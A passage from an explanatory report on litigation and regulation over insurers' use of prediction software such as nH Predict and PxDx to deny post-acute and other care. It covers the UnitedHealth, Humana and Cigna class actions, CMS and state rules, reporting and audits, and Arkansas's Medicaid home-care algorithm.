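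For that comparison, Elkins cited the Senate subcommittee's finding that the combined denial rate for post-acute care rose. But she excluded the policies for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals as irrelevant because naviHealth says it does not use nH Predict there. Those policies could help explain why the combined rate rose. If managers told reviewers to be stricter about rehabilitation in the same months that nursing denials rose, a general policy change would look like a more likely cause than the software. That evidence might have helped UnitedHealth.

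The withheld source code and data matter less to the lawsuit than to people outside it. The patients can try to prove a broken promise from emails, training slides and staff targets. Outside researchers will not learn from that evidence how often the forecasts are wrong, and they may not see all the documents, because the parties have filed motions to keep material under seal.

The company was due to produce the documents by 30 March. Its lawyers asked for another month, citing the volume of data and records "going back nearly nine years", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*. Elkins granted the extra month and, in May, another short extension. By 10 August, nobody had testified in a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial.

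### The dispute over overpaid premiums

If the patients prove a breach, the court will have to decide how much they are owed. Their lawyers have proposed two measures. One is compensation for what each patient lost when payment stopped. The other is a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for a plan that promised decisions by physicians but, according to the patients, delivered something less.

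The second measure suits a class action far better. Suppose a plan has a million members, and 10,000 of them had a nursing stay cut short. Compensating those 10,000 may require someone to read 10,000 charts. If an economist instead estimates that the missing service made the plan worth $2 a month less to each member, the damages are $24 million a year, and nobody has to read the charts. But members who were never ill would share in the money, and the patient who broke her other hip would receive the same $24 as everyone else.

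But many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium to their plan, so it is unclear what they overpaid. That depends on how the government sets the price. Each year an insurer sends CMS a bid, its estimate of the cost of covering an average member. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark for the area. If the bid is higher, members pay the difference as a premium. If it is lower, the government keeps part of the difference and the plan spends the rest on extra benefits, such as dental care.

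In March 2026, the patients' lawyers asked for every bid UnitedHealth had submitted since 2017. They suspect that the company inflated its bids by predicting more post-acute care than it intended to cover. Suppose a bid was $10 a month too high but still below the benchmark, and the plan receives 65 percent of the difference to spend on extra benefits. An accurate bid would have given each member $6.50 more in benefits each month and saved the government $3.50. The premium would have been zero either way, so members would have lost benefits rather than overpaid.

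The theory also requires the insurer to have left its expected savings out of the bid. CVS staff hurried to find savings in 2021 in time for the company's bid, apparently so that the price could reflect them. If UnitedHealth did the same, its members received some of the benefit. The bid documents should help settle this, and UnitedHealth has agreed to produce some of them.

In response, UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would second-guess a price a regulator approved. Its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) cites an appeals court's rule that a plaintiff cannot recover the difference between the approved price and the one the regulator might have approved if the company had behaved properly. The rule applies even when the plaintiff alleges fraud. It is meant to leave prices to the agency that understands them and to prevent lawsuits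 from giving some customers a discount that others do not get.

The patients reply that a regulator cannot have approved what it did not know about. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) cites a 2023 decision in which the same Judge Tunheim refused to apply the doctrine because a car insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to its regulator. Whether the doctrine applies here may therefore depend on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict when it submitted its bids.

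The two sides have so far fought mainly about timing. UnitedHealth asked to add the defence more than a year after the deadline, saying it had learned of the bid theory only on 30 April 2026. The patients pointed out that they had listed a "price premium" among their damages in July 2024. Both can be right, because a claim that members overpaid need not involve misleading CMS. On 1 September, Elkins let the company add the defence, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but she did not rule on whether it applies. Even if it does, it would not affect compensation for patients whose stays the insurer cut short.

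The schedule has slipped several times. The patients once had until 18 September 2026 to ask the court to certify a class. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, with UnitedHealth's response due in March 2027 and the case ready for trial about 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed again, since Elkins gave the patients' experts another month at the September hearing and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law, which tracks health lawsuits, lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

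### The Humana case

Members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans, including JoAnne Barrows, sued the company in Kentucky in December 2023, a month after the Lokken suit. They allege in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that Humana used nH Predict "in place of real doctors". According to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*, the complaint also repeats the Lokken figures of a 90 percent success rate on appeal and an appeal rate of about 0.2 percent. Two insurers are unlikely to have had identical results, so the figures probably do not come from Humana's own records.

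Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings in Kentucky let more of the case go ahead. Her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on 15 August in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, granted only part of Humana's request for dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that fraud and unjust enrichment claims survived alongside the contract claims, because Humana allegedly failed to tell members that it used AI in coverage decisions. In Minnesota, Tunheim had held that the Medicare Act preempted the unjust enrichment claim. Neither judge has to follow the other, so until an appeals court rules, a patient's rights may depend on where the lawsuit is.

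The fraud claim could matter a good deal because it alleges that Humana hid its use of AI, which does not depend on the exact wording of the plan. A patient who can sue only for breach of contract has a case only if the insurer made a promise.

Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that the company used nH Predict to refuse coverage. In a *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which the two sides filed together to plan the case, Humana added that its physicians decide each case individually and that the proposed class probably includes millions of people. If physicians did decide each case individually, Humana has both a defence to the claim and a reason to oppose a class action.

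Humana bought services from naviHealth, an outside company that became a competitor's subsidiary in 2020. Some of the people who know how staff used the forecasts therefore never worked for Humana, and Humana said in *Joint Status Report* (2026) that it may question former naviHealth employees. The Senate's figures are also weaker evidence for the patients here, because Humana's nursing denials did not rise as UnitedHealthcare's did.

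In July 2026 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the patients sixteen more weeks to file their class certification motion, moving the deadline to 15 October (*Order*, 2026). Humana's response is due on 13 January 2027 and the patients' reply on 13 April.

### The Cigna case

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over PxDx, a process in which medical directors sign batches of denials for mismatched codes. Some of their lawyers also represent the Lokken patients, and the argument is similar. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the patients say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that the patients had fundamentally misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

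The facts about the software may be easier to establish here than in the nH Predict cases. A code is either on Cigna's list or not, and the company records how quickly its physicians clear the claims. The court may have to decide whether a physician who signs without opening the file has made the promised decision.

ERISA has been an obstacle for the patients. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, their most direct route to money, and the remaining claims of three of them, including Kisting-Leung. Cigna (2025) describes these rulings in its answer to the lawsuit. The other three could still seek equitable relief under ERISA and sue under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, only two of them, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were still named as plaintiffs.

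This case has more evidence than the other two. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The two sides share documents and witnesses with a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

| Case | Claims that survived | Class certification motion due | Trial |
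|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Contract; good faith and fair dealing | 31 December 2026 under the May order | About December 2027 |
| Barrows v. Humana | Contract; good faith and fair dealing; fraud; unjust enrichment | 15 October 2026 | Schedule to follow the class ruling |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | ERISA equitable relief; California unfair competition | 15 October 2026; in August the parties proposed 29 October | 30 November 2027 |

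A viral post in September 2026 presented the UnitedHealth suit as breaking news and the 90 percent error rate as fact. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of insurers, corrected both points in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). He also observed that three of the country's largest insurers were defending such suits at the same time.

### Who belongs in the class

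All three cases probably depend on class certification. A judge can certify a class for damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those particular to each person, and if the lawyers can identify the members.

A recent ruling in the same federal district as the Lokken case suggests that the Lokken patients could have trouble getting a class certified. Members of plans run by UMR, a UnitedHealth company, said it had failed to cover preventive care for HIV in full. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Blackwell refused to certify a class in March 2026. The members' expert had tried to identify class members by inferring from billing data why doctors had ordered certain tests, and the judge did not find that method rigorous enough.

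The Lokken patients could face the same objection. Billing data can show that payment for a nursing stay stopped on day 17, but not whether it stopped because of the forecast, the physician's reading of the notes or the patient's recovery. If the class includes only people who lost coverage because of nH Predict's forecast, its lawyers need to identify them, perhaps from naviHealth's records of forecasts, review dates and referrals. A class of everyone who paid for a plan would avoid the problem, which is another reason the dispute over premiums matters.

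Few of these claims are worth bringing as individual lawsuits. Lokken's family lost at most about 80 days of coverage, and collecting the evidence would cost much more than those days were worth. UnitedHealth has said that thousands of employees were involved in ending coverage across the proposed class.

### Employers who say they paid too much

In October 2026, six large employers accused UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims, rather than denying them, and of not disclosing fees, Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*. Their health plans are self-insured, so the employers, not UnitedHealth, pay for any wrongful approval.

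In an earlier lawsuit, filed in June 2023, the food company Kraft Heinz alleged that the insurer Aetna, its administrator since at least 2007, had taken more than $1.3 billion from it to pay providers and had kept millions in undisclosed fees, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Kraft Heinz sues Aetna for alleged claims data mismanagement*. The company also complained of a "non-human review process". It had begun asking for its own claims data in 2021 and said that it first received records that Aetna had selected and edited. It obtained more in 2022.

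Kraft Heinz also alleged that Aetna checked claims far less strictly when an employer was paying than when Aetna was. If that is true, Aetna was more likely to approve claims wrongly when the employer paid and to deny them wrongly when it would have had to pay itself, so others bore the cost of both kinds of error. The savings from automation help explain how this could happen. Suppose that automatically approving a $1,000 claim saves the administrator $76 in staff time, and that 10 percent of automatic approvals are mistakes a reviewer would have caught. Those mistakes cost an average of $100 per claim approved. An insurer spending its own money would pay for the review, but an administrator spending an employer's money saves $76 by skipping it, while the employer loses $100.

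Kraft Heinz also objected to how Aetna recovered overpayments. When Aetna found that it had overpaid a doctor, it could deduct the sum from the next payment it owed that doctor. Kraft Heinz alleged, in a passage quoted by Healthcare Dive, that the next payment usually came from a different plan, most often one that Aetna insured itself. In those cases, Kraft Heinz would have paid the original bill and Aetna would have kept the recovered money. Federal courts have disagreed about whether this practice, known as cross-plan offsetting, breaches ERISA.

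These are allegations, and employers have their own reasons to blame an administrator for high costs. But employers are far better placed than patients to find a mistake and sue over it, because an auditor can check thousands of paid bills for patterns. Even a company as large as Kraft Heinz had trouble getting the data. A patient who is wrongly denied coverage may have only a letter, and has no comparable set of records to request.

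An employer's losses are also easier to combine than patients' losses. If an administrator wrongly approves 10,000 claims of $500, one employer has lost $5 million and can sue without a class. If it wrongly denies 10,000 claims of $500, then 10,000 people have lost at most $500 each, and those who went without care have no bill to recover. ERISA widens the difference. When an administrator breaches its duties, a plan can sue to recover its losses, which may run to millions, but a patient injured by a denial cannot recover the cost of the injury. Kraft Heinz's plans brought the 2023 suit themselves (Kraft Heinz 2023).

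Employers do not always get a court hearing either. Kraft Heinz started private arbitration against Aetna in 2021 and went to court after Aetna argued that the ERISA claims fell outside the arbitration agreement. In spring 2026, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan was still trying to get a similar suit over overpaid claims dismissed, according to Georgetown Law's *Wesco Inc. et al. v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan*. Lawsuits like these still give administrators a reason to avoid wrongful approvals, and patients' suits have not yet created equal pressure to avoid wrongful denials.

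### What the courts have not decided

No court has ruled that an algorithm caused a denial. In her March order, Elkins left the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions for later in the case. Judges hearing individual appeals have found some of the denials wrong, as in Walter's case, but a wrong denial can result from a physician's carelessness as well as from an algorithm's forecast.

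Even complete records might not settle the question, because more than one step can contribute to a denial. Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay, so a coordinator schedules a review for day 17, doubts that the patient still qualifies and refers the case to a physician. The physician reads the notes for five minutes and refuses further payment. Without the forecast, the review would have taken place on another day and might have ended differently. But a physician did make the final decision, as promised in the plan documents. The court would have to decide whether that promise covers only the final decision or also the steps that led to it.

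The question is starker in the PxDx case, where a physician might sign 50 denials without opening a file. A ruling that such a signature counts as a decision would help UnitedHealth and Humana, whose physicians can at least claim to have read something, but a ruling that it does not would leave open how much reading is enough.

Any of these cases could settle before a judge rules. The companies would pay without admitting fault, the sealed documents might stay sealed, and the next patient to sue would have to start by requesting the same records.

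## Federal and state rules

The class actions concern whether insurers kept promises in their plan documents. Regulators can impose duties even on insurers that made no such promises, and since 2023 the federal government and about ten states have imposed them on insurers that use software to help deny care. Most of these rules specify who must make a denial and what that person must consider, but few require anyone to find out how many denials are wrong.

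### What Medicare Advantage plans must cover

CMS adopted its main rule for Medicare Advantage in April 2023, and plans have had to follow it since 1 January 2024. *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a CMS memo to insurers dated 6 February, explains the rule's requirements. A plan must cover care that meets traditional Medicare's criteria. Where those criteria are incomplete, the plan may add its own, but it must publish them on a free website, support them with widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical studies, and show that the benefits to patients are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care.

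These requirements address mistakes like one in HHS OIG's 2019 sample, where an insurer refused to cover a walking frame by applying a limit that Medicare's rules did not contain. Under the 2023 rule, an insurer could defend such a limit only by pointing to a gap in Medicare's criteria and to published evidence.

The rule also limits when a plan can substitute a cheaper care setting. If a hospital patient's doctor orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for one, the plan cannot refuse the stay or redirect the patient to home visits, though it can offer them as an option. In practice, the dispute is then about whether the patient meets the criteria, and clinicians can honestly disagree about that.

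Plans must consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendation and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. An approval must last as long as the care remains medically necessary, and a patient who leaves a nursing facility and returns within three days for the same treatment does not need a new one. Plans can still carry out continued-stay reviews and decide that the care is no longer necessary.

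### A forecast alone cannot end a stay

When insurers asked CMS whether the rule still allowed them to use algorithms, the agency replied that software can assist with a decision, but the insurer must make sure the result follows the rules. In one of its examples, which closely resembles nH Predict, software may predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" the care. The plan must reassess the patient before it sends the notice ending coverage, and it can stop paying only if the patient no longer meets the criteria for that level of care.

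Four of the ten invented patients with a 16.6-day forecast still need care after day 17. An insurer that stops paying for all four because of the forecast breaks this rule. Suppose instead that the forecast leads a coordinator to book a review for day 17, and a physician reads the notes and wrongly refuses one of the four. The insurer has reassessed the patient and has not relied on the forecast alone. The denial still breaks the coverage rules because the patient qualified, but an inspector would have to reread the notes to discover that. CMS did not specify whether a reassessment requires examining the patient or only reading the facility's records.

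CMS also told insurers that software may not change the published coverage criteria over time or apply criteria the insurer has not published. An insurer can comply and still raise the cutoff for automatic approval, because the criteria stay the same.

Patients have more protection when they appeal the end of a stay. The insurer then has the burden of proving that its decision was right, and must explain in detail why the care is no longer necessary or covered.

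### Safeguards that CMS dropped

The Biden administration proposed further rules in 2024, and the Trump administration decided which of them to keep. On 4 April 2025, CMS adopted a clarification that patients can always appeal a denial that affects treatment already under way. It did not adopt a section titled "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence" (CMS, 2025). Patil and Graham explain in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that the section would have prohibited plans from discriminating against members when using AI in prior authorization. CMS left open the possibility of future rules on AI.

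The dropped section would have added less than its title suggests. Federal law already prohibits discrimination in health programmes, and CMS had told plans in the 2024 memo to check their software for bias before using it. The proposal also concerned equal treatment, so a tool that led to wrongful denials equally often in every group could have complied.

CMS later removed a check that plans already had to make. Each plan has a committee that reviews its prior authorization policies every year. CMS had required the committee to include a health equity expert, to analyze each year whether the policies affected some groups more than others, and to publish that analysis. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) abolished all three requirements in April 2026 as duplicative or burdensome. The published analysis combined all services, so it might well have missed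 a disparity in nursing denials. A separate analysis for each service could have revealed one, but CMS had declined to require that a year earlier.

### California's law and the states that followed

State legislators have been more willing to regulate the software itself. California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), signed that September, applies to health insurers in the state and to contractors that review coverage requests for them. Software must base its output on the patient's own records and circumstances, not solely on group data. It may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation.

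California law already prohibited anyone but a qualified clinician from refusing care as medically unnecessary, according to *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Insurers' associations still opposed the bill unless the legislature removed a clause that gave clinicians final approval of decisions involving AI. The final law keeps the clinician requirement for denials, delays and changes to the requested care.

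Some of the California law's wording could restrict insurers more than its requirement for a clinician does. Software that sends a valid request to a queue for human review arguably delays it, so a regulator could use the ban on delay to question where an insurer sets its cutoff. Insurers could answer that a review within the legal time limit, normally five business days, is not a delay. The law also says a tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a member. Every wrongful denial that software helped produce might breach that clause, but the regulator would first have to identify the wrongful denials.

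The table compares California's law with four that other states passed in 2025.

| Law | Who decides | What the insurer must disclose | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A clinician; software may not deny, delay or modify care | Its use and oversight of software, in written policies that the public can request | State health regulators |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The medical director, who must review each denial individually | Nothing specific to software | No new power |
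| Maryland HB 820 | A clinician; software may not deny, delay or modify care | Whether it used software in making denials, in quarterly reports to the state | Insurance commissioner |
| Nebraska LB 77 | A physician; AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Its use of AI, to the state, doctors, members and the public | The law provides for audits |
| Texas SB 815 | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The screening criteria and their source, in each denial notice | Insurance commissioner, at any time |

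Small differences in wording determine which errors these laws could apply to. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts Arizona among four states that in 2025 stopped insurers from using AI to deny care. But the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) does not mention AI. An earlier version would have banned AI denials. The final act requires the medical director to use independent judgement and not to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". That wording covers a nurse's referral or a list of billing codes as well as a prediction, so the law could apply to batch signing like Cigna's even if the software is not AI. It has been in force since the end of June 2026.

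The Texas law also extends beyond AI, because it defines an algorithm as any computerised procedure that follows a set of steps. An earlier draft of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have banned insurers from using algorithms even to suggest or recommend a denial. The final act omits those words but keeps the phrase "wholly or partly". An insurer can argue that legislators chose to let software give advice, and a patient can argue that a physician who follows that advice has let the software make part of the decision.

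Nebraska's rule is easier to satisfy. *Nebraska Statutes § 44-5443* prohibits an AI algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a denial, so an insurer can comply by showing that something else also contributed to the decision. The disclosure duty is broader. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, insurers' review companies must tell the state, doctors, members and the public whether they use AI to review requests. In *ensuring transparency prior authorization act signed into law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed the act, which also requires a physician in the same or a similar specialty to hear appeals.

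Penalties also vary by state. California's regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Alston & Bird's *New Maryland Law Regulates Use of AI in Health Care Utilization Management* (2025) lists misdemeanour charges, fines, suspension of an insurer's certificate and restitution to harmed patients. Of these, only restitution pays the patient, because fines go to the state. The Arizona and Texas acts set no penalties, so enforcement there depends on the states' existing powers over insurers.

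### The laws of 2026

States passed six more laws between March and May 2026, according to a law firm's review, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). Alabama's law, in force since October, requires insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group data or discriminate, and that they periodically check its accuracy. Washington's requires insurers to report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the help of AI. Utah's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires insurers to disclose their use of AI and clinicians to reach a judgement independent of the software's recommendation.

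Georgia took the most permissive approach. From January 2027, its insurers may use AI in decisions as long as a licensed provider reviews and approves each denial. Indiana's law concerns payment. An insurer may not use AI as the sole basis for downcoding, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed, unless a health professional has read the patient's record. Doctors and hospitals may not use AI to submit claims unless a person checks them. The law therefore guards against errors that cost insurers money as well as errors that save them money.

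According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Summary of Insurance Laws Enacted in 2026* (2026), Maryland's second law adds admissions to nursing and rehabilitation facilities to the state's annual report on denials. Silverboard and colleagues note that the commissioner can also investigate an insurer whose denials rise significantly. A similar power over Medicare Advantage could have prompted an inquiry into UnitedHealthcare's nursing denials well before 2023.

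A more ambitious Maryland bill would have required an insurer to act if a significant share of one tool's denials led to formal complaints within six months, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Its sponsor withdrew it in February, according to LegiScan's *MD HB795* (2026). The bill came close to regulating errors directly, but because it depended on complaints, an insurer could have stayed below the threshold by correcting only the denials that patients were likely to contest.

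### Patients whom the state laws do not reach

State laws have little effect on the patients in most of the cases described so far, because federal law displaces state standards for Medicare Advantage coverage. California requires an insurer to agree on a care plan with the treating provider before it cuts off care already under way, but that rule would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived there.

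The other large gap is self-funded plans, in which employers pay claims themselves rather than buying insurance. ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and they cover most workers with employer coverage, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Fully insured employer plans remain subject to state law. Two colleagues with the same insurer's name on their cards can therefore have different rights if one is in their employer's self-funded plan and the other is in a fully insured plan through a spouse's job.

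ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF notes that the Department of Labor, which enforces the law, has not explained what that means when software is involved. Employers must also act in members' interests and monitor their vendors, but members' lawsuits to enforce these duties for health plans have so far failed.

Some of the laws that do apply may be struck down or overridden. In July 2025, soon after Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, the Trump administration recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with rules it considered burdensome. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By May 2026 the administration had also published a framework asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws while keeping general protections against fraud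 and consumer harm.

The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself, although the threat of a federal lawsuit may still discourage states. Congress could override state laws, but which ones would depend largely on how it defined an AI law. Arizona's law would be hard to classify that way because it regulates medical directors. Maryland's and California's laws mention AI, but the states could defend them as part of their traditional authority over insurance.

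Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care when Silverboard and colleagues reviewed the field in late May 2026. The best-known bill on prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, has bipartisan support. The House passed an earlier version unanimously in 2022, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $16 billion over ten years. Patil and Graham expect a lower estimate for the current version because CMS has since adopted some of its provisions. The bill would require figures for each plan and service, as well as information about the use of AI. Another bill would allow only physicians to make denials. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

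### What insurers have to report

Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish which services need approval and the percentages of requests they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal. Patil and Graham criticize these disclosures because insurers report by contract, which can combine dozens of plans, and put every service into one total.

Those totals can hide large changes. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate barely changed between 2019 and 2022, although its denial rate for nursing admissions rose ninefold. Nationally, insurers deny less than 8 percent of all requests but more than half of requests for inpatient rehabilitation.

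CMS started a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and expects to require them from 2027. KFF warned in July that the data will not be available for several more years. CMS has not said whether it accepts the recommendations HHS OIG made after its studies of post-acute denials. In July, two senators asked Humana, CVS and UnitedHealthcare whether they would support a standard reporting format that separates the types of post-acute facility. In their letter to Humana, published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, they also asked what the company had done since October 2025 to keep predictions from unduly influencing its clinicians.

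Maryland already collects some of this information from the insurers it regulates. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires them to report the number of denials each quarter, the type of service and whether software was "used in making" the decision. According to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*, the first reports to include the software question were due on 30 January 2026, and insurers must also break down their figures by zip code.

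Insurers' answers may be hard to interpret. If a coordinator schedules a review using a forecast that the physician never sees, one insurer might report that software contributed to the denial and another that it did not. The types of service can also overlap. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials* mentions glucose monitors, which an insurer could count as either equipment or pharmacy products.

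Counts of denials also do not show which denials were wrong. The Maryland Hospital Association's *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions MHA Comment Letter* (2026) reports that the state has historically overturned more than half of the denials appealed to it, and that the value of denied hospital care rose by 47 percent between 2019 and 2024. Hospitals lose money when insurers refuse to pay, so they have an interest in presenting these figures as evidence of errors. But in September the association asked that insurers report whether each reversal came from new information, a second look at the same evidence or another cause, which would test its own argument.

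### Audits and fines

To check compliance with the 2023 rule, CMS planned 2024 audits of insurers covering about 88 percent of Medicare Advantage members. Physicians working for the agency would read denied requests and decide whether the plans had followed Medicare's criteria. This review is the part of the federal system most likely to catch a wrongful denial, because it does not depend on an appeal. Auditors would also check that plans had published their criteria and used reviewers with the right expertise. The audit plan in the memo does not include testing software or comparing forecasts with the dates when payment stopped.

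The agency can issue warnings, demand a corrective plan, impose fines or stop a plan from enrolling new members. The penalties can be large, but insurers' behaviour did not obviously change in the first months under the rule. Humana refused 13.5 percent of nursing admissions in June 2024, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022, and UnitedHealthcare's rate was about the same as before. One month of data cannot establish what would have happened without the rule, and a denial rate can rise while the denials become more accurate. HHS OIG also found that Humana refused 72 percent of rehabilitation requests, while 16 smaller insurers refused 41 percent on average. Auditors could sensibly examine that gap first.

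KFF's review of the federal and state rules in May 2026 mentions no fine or finding against an insurer for its use of a predictive algorithm. In the closest case it describes, the Department of Labor alleged that a large administrator of employers' health plans had automatically denied claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the care. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate members whose claims it had improperly denied. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the department relied on decades-old general duties under ERISA. So a regulator can act against automated denials without a special law, at least when the records show that nobody read the claims.

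State enforcement has barely begun, since Arizona's and Alabama's laws took effect only in the second half of 2026. California should produce evidence sooner, because its regulator must discuss compliance in its regular inspection reports. Fines may not be enough to deter insurers. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* points out that large insurers can easily absorb them. If an insurer has a 1 percent chance of paying a $10,000 fine for wrongly refusing a $1,000 scan, the fine costs it $100 on average, far less than the $1,000 it saves.

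### Whether it matters who signs

Insurers say they already meet the main requirement of these laws. When Maryland considered its bill, the League of Life and Health Insurers told legislators that denials "are always made by a human". Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions. If they are right, a law that reserves denials for clinicians will prevent few errors.

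The table sets some of the errors described earlier against the rule most likely to expose each one.

| Error | Rule most likely to catch it | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stops on the forecast date without a reassessment | CMS's 2024 memo | Forecasts, notice dates and clinical notes |
| A physician signs denials without opening the files | Arizona's individual review | Records of how long each file was open |
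| A physician reads the file and misjudges it | CMS audits | A second physician to reread the file |
| A high cutoff sends too many valid requests to review | Inspection powers in California, Maryland and Texas | The cutoff and the results at other settings |
| Forecasts are too short for poorer patients | Bans on discrimination | Errors broken down by income |

Only the first two errors are procedural failures that an inspector could prove without knowing whether the patient qualified. Proving the others requires testing the software or rereading the cases.

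The rules cover more than the signature. California requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy, and Maryland requires a review at least every quarter. At least 25 states have also issued guidance based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. The bulletin confirms that regulators can ask insurers and their vendors how they tested and validated an AI system.

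The weakness is that the insurer decides what accuracy means. An insurer that tests its software against its own staff's decisions, as CVS did, could test every quarter and improve its score while wrongly denying just as many patients. None of the state laws in the first table requires an outside physician to review denials that nobody appealed.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's law, argued that trained professionals who understand each patient's situation should have the final say. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, argued more specifically that software can contain data-entry errors or outdated medical criteria, which a clinician may notice. This is a good argument for review by an attentive clinician, though the experiments on wrong advice suggest that many clinicians would miss some of these errors. Alston & Bird, by contrast, raises the possibility that AI might judge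 medical necessity more favourably to patients than people do. To settle that, insurers would have to publish comparisons of AI and human decisions on the same cases.

A requirement for individual review can still prevent wrongful denials by making denials more expensive. If Arizona's regulator enforces the requirement strictly, an insurer there would lose money by refusing claims as small as those for Cigna's nerve tests, even correctly. The cost of review would hardly deter a plan from refusing a $14,000 nursing stay.

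## Public benefits, tenant screening and cash machines

Governments and landlords also use software to help make decisions about people who had no part in choosing it. Governments have no shareholders, so their mistakes show how much the problems with insurers' software depend on profit. Cash machines allow the opposite comparison, between businesses that all sought profit but did not all bear the losses from errors. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove their case, while British banks could usually leave the loss with the customer.

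### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays carers to help disabled people live at home. Nurses used to judge how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began setting the hours with an algorithm, which it both bought and ran. In a state lawsuit, recipients with profound physical disabilities alleged that the switch had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). At that rate, someone with eight hours of help a day would keep about four and a half.

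Federal judge D.P. Marshall Jr. noted in a 2016 order that the state had reduced approved care for people including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Neither condition gets better, so the cuts suggested a change in the method rather than in their needs. But a patient whose insurer stops paying on day 17 of a first nursing stay has no earlier decision to compare with the cutoff.

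The litigation exposed mistakes that nobody could have found by reading a letter announcing fewer hours. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that left out problems caused by diabetes, and it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which usually gave people too few hours. In the state case, the recipients challenged the validity of the rule that introduced the system, so the court did not have to decide how much care each of them needed. In November 2017, the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

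The lawsuits removed the faulty algorithm but left Arkansas to choose its replacement, and after 2018 the state switched to a simpler one. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side, the new system classified 30 percent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although their advocates had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Some of the 30 percent may really have been ineligible.

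### Fraud findings in Michigan

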